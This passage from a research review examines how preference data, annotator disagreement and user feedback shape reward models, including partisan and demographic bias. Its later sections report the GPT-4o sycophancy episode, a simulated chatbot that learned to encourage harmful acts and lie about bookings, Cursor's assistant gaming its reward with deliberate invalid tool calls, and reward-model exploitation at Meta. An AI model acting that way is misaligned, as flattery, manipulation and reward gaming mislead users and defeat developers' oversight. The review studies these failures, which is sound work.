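They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, by keeping pairs with well-written prompts in which the independent reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. The first version had 170,000 pairs and scored 54.2 overall, but it did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following. The researchers found that filtering had reduced requests for information from 48.6% of the data in TuluDPO to 28.5%, and reasoning tasks from 19.0% to 5.8%. (Elsewhere they put TuluDPO's share of information requests at 38%, so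 the first drop may have been smaller.) They added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information and reasoning with prompts of only average quality. The final version scored 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO.

The researchers noticed the problem because they had benchmarks for the missing skills. If the filter had removed most of the judgements on how to discuss religion, all 14 scores might have stayed the same.

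### Estimated label noise

Some methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, to several datasets. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers on more than a third of comparisons. A tool that flags 39% of HH-RLHF may therefore be detecting ordinary disagreement, so these figures are not reliable error rates.

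The method that Pan and colleagues propose, SelectiveRM, scores single answers instead of pairs. It repeats four steps during training:

1. Represent each prompt and answer as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded label with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction.
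3. Find the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data, and leave the rest unmatched.
4. Update the reward model using only the matched data.

Suppose nine of ten similar answers that plan a five-day fast are labeled "harmless" and one is labeled "harmful". If the developer sets the method to match 90% of the data, it will probably leave out the "harmful" label, because that label contradicts the model's predictions for similar texts.

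The researchers tested SelectiveRM by flipping some of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. It reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its error was also lower than that of all 15 other noise-handling methods they tried, though the best of those came close. When SelectiveRM had to match all the data, its error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.072 instead of 0.057. It worked best when the share of data it matched was roughly the share of labels that had not been flipped.

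This is good evidence that SelectiveRM can handle random labeling errors, because the researchers knew which labels they had corrupted. But nobody knows the true error rate of an ordinary dataset, and the method assumes that correct labels fit those of similar examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern. It can also fail when correct labels are unusual, since it would treat the label of the annotator who once had an eating disorder like a randomly flipped label.

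### Training on the split

Researchers can also keep the disagreement and train the reward model on it. Much of this work uses MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair and records which of 227 anonymous annotators gave each judgement, how strongly they preferred an answer and why.

The simplest change is to train on the share of votes instead of the majority label, so that a three-to-one vote counts as 75%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on MultiPref. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on the human choices in PPE Preference (57.1% against 59.3%). Majority labels also made the model overconfident. Its Brier score on PPE Preference, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.295, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50%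 every time. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236. With HelpSteer3 data, vote shares gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

A vote share still produces only one score per answer. If people are split, the two answers get similar scores, just as they would if everybody were indifferent. A variance-aware reward model therefore predicts both an average score r and a spread s for each answer:

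P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine how large the spreads are. Fang and colleagues proved that two "anchors", labels saying whether an answer passes a low and a high quality threshold, are enough to determine the spreads. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that passes the lower one with 84% probability and the upper one with 50% has an average score of 1 and a spread of 2. If it passes the lower threshold with 98% probability instead, its average is still 1 but its spread is 1.

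With anchor labels from an AI judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for the model trained on MultiPref and from 79.4% to 83.8% for the one trained on HelpSteer3. On PPE Preference, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the MultiPref model and rose by 0.5 points for the HelpSteer3 model, so the method did little to improve predictions of what people chose. The baseline models had no AI quality labels, which may account for part of the gain on RewardBench.

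The researchers also found that picking answers by the low end of their range led to higher scores from another reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar method against jailbreaks, and it has the same drawback on contested questions.

### Strength of preference

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use disagreement as a sign of how strong a preference is. Their method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. For two comparisons, with gap s₁ for the stronger preference and s₂ for the weaker one, the loss is

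loss = −log(exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)) − log(exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1))

Suppose annotators voted 4–0 on one pair of answers and 3–1 on another, and a reward model gives one pair a reward gap of 2 and the other a gap of 1, both in favour of the majority's answer. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss totals 0.44 whichever pair has the larger gap. ResponseRank's loss is 0.72 if the 4–0 pair has the larger gap and 1.53 if the 3–1 pair does.

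Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and matched the ordinary result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response times performed poorly, although people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Annotators for MultiPref also had to answer several extra questions, which may have obscured this pattern.

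The dissenting vote shrinks the gap, but the model still learns that the majority's answer is better. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of how strongly people prefer an answer. Four people may all slightly prefer a shorter answer, while a question about abortion can split people who all feel strongly.

### Correcting for annotators' biases

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep every judgement but try to separate the quality of an answer from the annotator's bias. The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't affect the outcome, such as length. Each annotator k then gets a number θ_k for how much she favours answers with that attribute:

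P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(d_A − d_B))))

Here d is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Training estimates the scores and biases together, but the finished model uses only the scores.

In one experiment, the researchers added signatures with recognisably male or female names to pairs of answers and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured the women's names. Before training, a small language model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time. Ordinary training on these votes raised this to 96%, while the corrected training raised it to 55%. Across two attributes and two models, the correction removed 81–95% of the shift. With MultiPref's real annotators, ordinary training made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the correction removed about half of the increase.

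Votes alone can't show how much of a shared tendency is bias. If every annotator chooses the longer answer 73% of the time, longer answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and every annotator may have a one-point bias toward them, since both explanations predict the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes determine only the *differences* between annotators' biases, if their comparisons overlap enough. The overall level has to be set separately. By default the model keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training, but a developer can set another target. The researchers call the choice of target, like the choice of attribute, "a normative decision" and say that it should involve the people affected.

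The method corrects for a feature of the answer and uses no information about the annotator's motive. Few people would object to correcting for a signature, but if a developer named "opposes the property tax" as the attribute, the same procedure would remove much of the annotators' shared opposition to the tax, whether it came from self-interest, moral conviction or party loyalty.

The correction also doesn't preserve the views of separate groups. For one attribute, 20 simulated annotators had the opposite bias from the rest. The method's estimates of individual biases had a 0.98 correlation with the true values. But the chatbot receives no information about who is judging its answers, so only the average bias can affect what it says.

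### What happens to dissent

Suppose three of four annotators choose answer A and one chooses B, and a trusted reward model also favours A. The methods treat the fourth judgement very differently:

| Method | Treatment of the vote for B |
|---|---|
| Skywork's consistency filter | Removes it, or reverses it into a vote for A |
| Difficulty-based selection | Keeps it, and may rank it among the most useful |
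| SelectiveRM | Probably ignores it if similar texts have the opposite label |
| Variance-aware model | Counts it as a quarter of the vote |
| ResponseRank | Uses it to reduce A's lead |
| BA-DPO | Keeps it, and may explain part of it as bias |

A consistency filter can do the most damage here without lowering a benchmark score. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 judgements, 9,000 come from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one. Members of both groups judge every pair, and nobody makes mistakes. The groups agree on 80% of the pairs and choose opposite answers on the other 20%. A reward model trained on all the data follows the majority, so a filter that removes judgements contradicting its predictions removes 200. These are only 2% of the dataset, but they include every judgement in which the smaller group differed from the larger one. If the developer reverses these judgements instead,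 the smaller group appears to agree with the majority about everything.

Before filtering, the vote on each disputed pair was 90% to 10%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points between the two answers' scores. After filtering, the vote is unanimous, and training pushes the scores further apart. The models trained on the original and filtered data both rank the majority's answer first, so a benchmark with majority labels gives them identical accuracy. A benchmark that excludes disputed pairs can't reveal the change either. To detect it, a developer would need test data that record the split and a measure such as the Brier score, which penalises a model for predicting nearly 100% when the correct figure is 90%.

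*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a filter that does the opposite. To build a reward model for a minority, the researchers kept only the pairs on which a general reward model disagreed with the minority's label, then weighted those pairs and used them to adjust the reward model. In the example, this would keep exactly the 200 judgements that a consistency filter deletes. In real data, it would also keep the minority's careless mistakes, since the general model disagrees with those too. The filter also makes the group look more unusual than it is.

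No published training experiment seems to have measured whose judgements a consistency filter removes. The closest evidence is the PluriHarms analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. That analysis used a questionable measure of consistency, which mostly screened out people who saw less harm.

MultiPref would allow a better test because it identifies annotators. A researcher could apply a filter and calculate what share of each person's judgements it removes. If the filter removes 20% of judgements on average but 40% of one annotator's, she may be careless or hold unusual views. Showing her some of the removed pairs again would help the researcher tell which.

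## Training experiments on whose judgements are used

Besides filtering judgements, developers can choose whose judgements to use. Researchers have tested how much this choice matters by training models on different groups' ratings and by comparing finished reward models with different groups' opinions.

These experiments usually vary who gives the judgements, but not their reasons for giving them. A preference can be common in a group without being group-identifying, so a difference between groups shows that it matters whom a developer asks, but doesn't show that anyone was favouring their own side.

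### Ratings from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile. The answers came from a language model without safety filters.

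The groups differed in how they rated the same material:

| Comparison | Rating | Change in odds | If the second group agrees half the time, the first agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | −18% | 45% of the time |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
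| Black and white participants | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black and white participants | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating the answers "18% less toxic", but their percentages are changes in odds, which sound larger than the differences in people's ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so an annotator's group is a poor guide to her rating. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was only 0.33 for toxicity ratings among conservatives, 0.38 among both men and women, and 0.44 among Black participants.

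The regression can't show why conservatives gave higher ratings, because it estimates only an overall difference. The researchers had told the language model to write some answers as a Republican voter, some as a believer in patriarchy and some as an empathetic person, and comparing ratings across these personas could have revealed something about motives. If conservatives gave higher ratings mainly to the Republican voter's answers, they may have been favouring their own side, or they may simply have agreed with what the answers said. If their ratings were higher by a similar amount for all the answers, they probably had a different idea of what counts as sensitive.

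Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and used the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results on a 100-point scale. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on it than models trained on Black participants'.

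The last two results don't show that liberals and white people are better at teaching emotional awareness. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so they seem to have had a different standard, and GPT-4o-mini's standard determined which models scored higher. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 85% of them, but Black participants might still have preferred the models trained on their own group's ratings, and nobody asked them whether they did. The samples were also small. There were only 138 Black participants, so each side of the racial comparison had at most 690 ratings.

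Using the same gender-related prompts for everyone makes the groups easy to compare, but the results may not apply to questions about medicine, religion or taxes. The choice of prompts may also explain why men and women differed in their toxicity ratings while liberals and conservatives did not detectably differ.

### How the ratings were combined

The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. They compared five methods by how much each reduced toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers of labels here are estimates from the size of the dataset and the share of answers on which raters disagreed, which was about 85%:

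| Method | Approximate number of labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,500 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,800 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,800 | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,800 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that inclusive methods make models safer. But keeping every rating also provides three times as many labels as a majority vote and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity, so the poor result for unanimous ratings may be mostly due to the small dataset. The researchers could have checked this by training models on 260 answers chosen at random.

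The number of labels doesn't explain everything, because averaging did much better than majority voting with the same number. A more likely reason is that there was often no majority, since about three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. If three people give 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, whereas the majority method picks one of the three ratings at random. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. Averaging hides dissent as much as majority voting does, yet it came close to the best result, so the benefit seems to come from using all the ratings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that preserving minority opinions makes a model safer.

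Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the original ratings, and they dropped every neutral rating from the binary version, so it had less data as well as less detail. A finer scale may also produce more preference pairs, because "agree" and "strongly agree" become a tie when there are only two options.

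Models became 0.243 less toxic when trained on toxicity ratings alone, but only 0.159 less toxic when trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt, reduced toxicity by just 0.020 with the same combined data.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A different approach is to take finished reward models and ask whose opinions their scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models, using survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. The method has four steps:

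1. Give the reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, and record the scores.
2. Convert the scores into percentages, so that higher-scoring answers get larger shares.
3. Calculate how far these shares would have to move along the answer scale to match the answers of a particular group.
4. Divide by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. The average over all questions is the model's alignment with that group.

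Suppose a question has three ordered answers, and a reward model gives them scores of 1, 0 and 0. These scores convert to shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. If 20%, 30% and 50% of a group choose these answers, the model's alignment with the group is 0.67.

The reward models matched some groups consistently better than others. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and also did relatively well for people with incomes under $30,000. They did worst for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was similar across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67, and was most stable for income (0.91) and political party (0.83).

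This ranking is not good evidence of political favouritism, because the measure favours reward models that score answers about equally. In the example, a reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.85, higher than the model whose scores differed. Likewise, a reward model that scores answers almost equally will look closer to a group whose members are divided than to one whose members mostly agree. People with strong political views often answer alike, which may partly explain why they ranked low.

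Elle also tested whether a prompt could make a reward model represent a particular group, such as by telling it to answer as a woman. The effects were small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without the instruction. In a separate test of stereotypes, such prompts made two reward models more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences and one less likely. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect a group's judgements will probably have to collect those judgements. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer models might respond better. Li, Fang and colleagues, in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, also found significant differences in how reward models treat demographic groups.

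### Partisan bias

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for political bias. They had a language model write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, with both on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

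Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on true and false statements, such as scientific facts, instead of human preferences, after removing the little political content they found. Eleven of these 12 models still scored left-leaning statements higher, so left-leaning annotators may not be the only cause of the bias. To test whether superficial wording was responsible, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. Wording seemed to explain the result for one of the four datasets but not the others, so they left the cause open.

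The bias also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored especially well on climate change and labour unions, while both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes. On the property tax question, these models might well have given the homeowner's self-regarding preference a higher score, whatever their general slant. A gap between left and right scores isn't always a fault. If one side's statement about the climate fits the evidence better, a reward model trained on scientific facts should give it a higher score.

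Developers can also give a model a political slant on purpose. For *PoliTune* (2024), researchers built a right-leaning preference dataset in which a language model wrote the rejected answers from the Democratic party's point of view. Training on this dataset moved another language model to the right. The experiment shows that preference data can transmit a group's views. Because the data imitated party positions that nobody had to hold, the experiment doesn't measure how often real annotators choose out of loyalty.

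### What reward models keep from their base models

Such biases may come partly from the base model, the language model that developers normally build a reward model from. The base model has already learned from vast amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the base model's values remain in the reward model.

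Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", than those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier study found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. One model's top answers were versions of "Freedom", and the other's were versions of "Love". The base models showed a similar difference before any reward training.

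Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second source. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the pairs mattered little. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

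Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may also have preserved the base model's values.

This limits what a developer can achieve by selecting data. Even a perfectly chosen set the size of MultiPref, which has only 10,000 pairs, might leave many of the base model's values in place. Strict filtering could make this worse, because cutting 100,000 pairs to the best 10,000 may remove many bad labels but also weaken the influence of human judgements on values that the remaining pairs rarely touch. Christian and colleagues point out that choosing a base model is therefore partly a choice of values.

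But Christian and colleagues used general preference data, most of which probably had little to do with love or freedom. Data aimed at a particular value may work much faster. Ali and colleagues substantially reduced toxicity with about 5,500 toxicity ratings. Christian and colleagues also relied mainly on one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not have much effect on a long reply about, say, caring for an elderly parent. They suggest that pretraining is the source of the bias that Fulay and colleagues found, but they didn't test political statements.

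### Keeping groups or individuals apart

A developer can train several reward models instead of deciding whose judgements should shape one. MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group of people, but then uses them to train a single chatbot. Other methods give each person their own reward model.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) begins by training a small set of reward functions that all annotators share. Each annotator gets her own weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. Her score for an answer is

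r = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₖVₖ

where V₁ is the first shared function's score for the answer and w₁ is her weight for that function. Suppose one function favours low taxes and another favours help for the poor. The answer against the property tax scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and the answer that helps the poorest scores 0 and 3. If the homeowner's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, her totals are 1.4 and 0.9, so the model predicts that she will choose the answer against the tax 62% of the time. For a neighbour with the opposite weights, the totals are 0.6 and 2.1, and the model predicts that he will choose the other answer 82% of the time.

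Because people share the same functions, the developer has to learn only a few numbers about each person. But the functions aren't labelled. Training finds whatever patterns best predict people's choices, so one function might combine a dislike of taxes with a preference for short answers. The method isn't guaranteed to separate self-interest from conscience or loyalty.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a few of a person's past choices to summarise her tastes as a short list of numbers. Because a few choices leave room for doubt, the system estimates a range of likely values for each number. The reward model uses values from these ranges, along with the prompt and answer, to calculate a score. During training, the system learns to predict people's choices while keeping the summaries close to a common starting distribution,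 which limits how much it infers from a few choices.

Methods that learn about individuals have an advantage over methods that sort people by demographic group, given how much the members of each group disagreed in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. A reward model for women would badly serve a woman who rates toxicity as most men do. Individual models also don't require a developer to ask about anyone's ethnicity or politics.

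Either approach can protect a minority from being outvoted, but it can also protect one group's hostility towards another. Suppose 100 annotators include 40 from one group and 60 from a rival group, and 70% of the first group but 5% of the second prefer an answer that mocks the second group. In the pooled data, 31% of annotators prefer the mocking answer, so a shared reward model scores it 0.8 points below a respectful one. A separate reward model for the first group scores it about 0.85 points above the respectful answer. The second group's objections then have no influence on the chatbot that mocks them. The philosophical case for treating group loyalty leniently is much weaker here than when a minority is objecting to a slur.

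Separate models might also drift further apart if people choose the chatbot that already agrees with them and then train it with their feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines this risk using artificial feedback based on the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans. The researchers trained models on the 500 questions, out of 1,078 available, on which the parties differed most, and tested them on 160 others also chosen for large differences. Choosing such questions makes any divergence easier to detect, but ordinary feedback, much of which concerns length and layout, would probably divide the models less. The surveys record opinions about issues, so the experiment is better suited to studying political disagreement than hostility between groups.

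A developer could personalise only what mainly concerns the user, such as tone, level of detail or advice about a religious diet, and use a shared reward model for how answers treat other people. This would keep many of the benefits of separate models without giving each group a chatbot that insults its rivals. But somebody has to decide which questions concern only the user, and many affect other people too. The homeowner's tax, for instance, affects both her own finances and the funding of other people's schools.

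## Evidence from deployed systems and developers' reports

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can collect judgements from millions of people at almost no cost. Users rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keep writing, or leave. Most are reacting to a reply about their own concerns, so their preferences are mostly self-regarding. They also react before they know whether the advice was good. Developers have reported the results of training on such feedback. A product update usually changes several things at once, so these reports can reveal a failure but rarely isolate its cause.

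### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

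OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data.

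OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user wants to quit her job tonight. A cautious answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while an encouraging answer scores 1 and 2. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the cautious answer wins by 2 to 1.5. With equal weights, the encouraging answer wins by 3 to 2, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are the same as before.

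OpenAI established that the model had become more sycophantic, that the update included the new signal from thumbs data, and that its tests had missed the problem. It only suspected that this signal contributed, and called this an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with and without each change, and it reports no such comparison in either account.

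The company was even less sure about the role of memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Later evidence makes that role more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on messages from invented users, many of whom made claims that called for correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of someone else made little difference.

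The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a random group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to do well on.

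Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't say how it would measure this. It didn't say it would stop training on thumbs data. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI had come close to treating users' approval as a decision, and now described it as evidence the company had to interpret.

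### What users approve of

User feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows that approval can change with time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of being persecuted, declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote a romantic message for the user to send word for word.

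Users gave such conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when a conversation showed that the user had acted on the advice or adopted a value judgement that was not her own. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. For example, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude said "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the mistake.

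These comparisons can't show that the advice caused the ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, only some users gave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the pattern is a good reason to ask users again later. Even then, user feedback would omit other people's interests. For example, a user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls her partner a narcissist, but her partner can't rate it.

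Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of behaviour. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest didn't much change how often the behaviour occurred. The reward model therefore didn't strongly reflect the preference in the thumbs data, but it did little to prevent the behaviour either.

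### Training directly on users' reactions

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on user feedback with a small model, Llama-3-8B, while other language models played the users. Each round of training made replies more likely if they had earned a thumbs-up and less likely if they had earned a thumbs-down.

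In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but in one where a booking tool failed, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming it had booked the ticket and started talking users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

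The models in the experiment are now old. The experiment also can't show how many real people would reward bad behaviour, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward it. It does show why users' feedback carries a risk that hired annotators' feedback usually doesn't. A model often has a lot of information about the user, whereas it normally has none about the annotator who will judge its answer.

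*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding assistant on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether a user keeps an edit is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because programmers can run the code before deciding.

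The assistant also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had discarded examples in which the assistant made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The assistant learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1 and the assistant has a 20% chance of success. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so the assistant does better if its attempt is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The assistant had also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score.

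When a system keeps learning from its own conversations, a rule for discarding data can also remove evidence of the system's failures, which is a different danger from filtering out unusual opinions.

### Engagement at Meta

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give an unusually full account of how Meta trained a model to hold people's attention. The model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers repeated four steps:

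1. They sampled users' conversations, removed private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and let no character supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. The developers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these choices, and other models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes.
3. They trained the chat model on high-scoring replies and then used reinforcement learning.
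4. They compared the new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test.

The tests measured two things. Breadth is how regularly the average user engaged with the characters during the week. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. These are the results for the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024. The last column gives how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's:

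| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show only six. In four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant. The versions also differed in more than their preference data. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison, about as much as that version's entire gain.

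Version 12 did best with the reward model but worst with users. The developers concluded that it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and decided to keep the figure in the last column below 65%. They say that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. A more useful warning sign may be that, on conversations from internal testing, the reward model preferred version 12's replies only 43.7% of the time, the lowest figure for any version.

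The developers decided against using users' reactions directly in reinforcement learning because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and a model trained on these reactions learned to reward flattery. People also tended to press the button after the final answer but not after a useful clarifying question. The developers therefore used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose example replies for training.

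They also tested whether reward models learn better from unanimous judgements. Three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the developers trained reward models on different selections of the labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels chosen at random | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for each pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
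| One random label for each pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all three judgements agreed made almost no difference. In a second kind of reward model, which compares two replies directly, it helped by less than a point. The unanimous set was smaller, so the model may have learned more from each pair, but finding those pairs meant judging every pair three times. At least when the goal is engaging conversation, a developer can probably spend the money better on single judgements of more pairs.

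Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy for *testing* reward models, because training clearly improved accuracy only on the pairs on which annotators were unanimous. But some of that noise may be differences in taste, which a test of only unanimous pairs leaves out.

### Does engagement measure a preference that should count?

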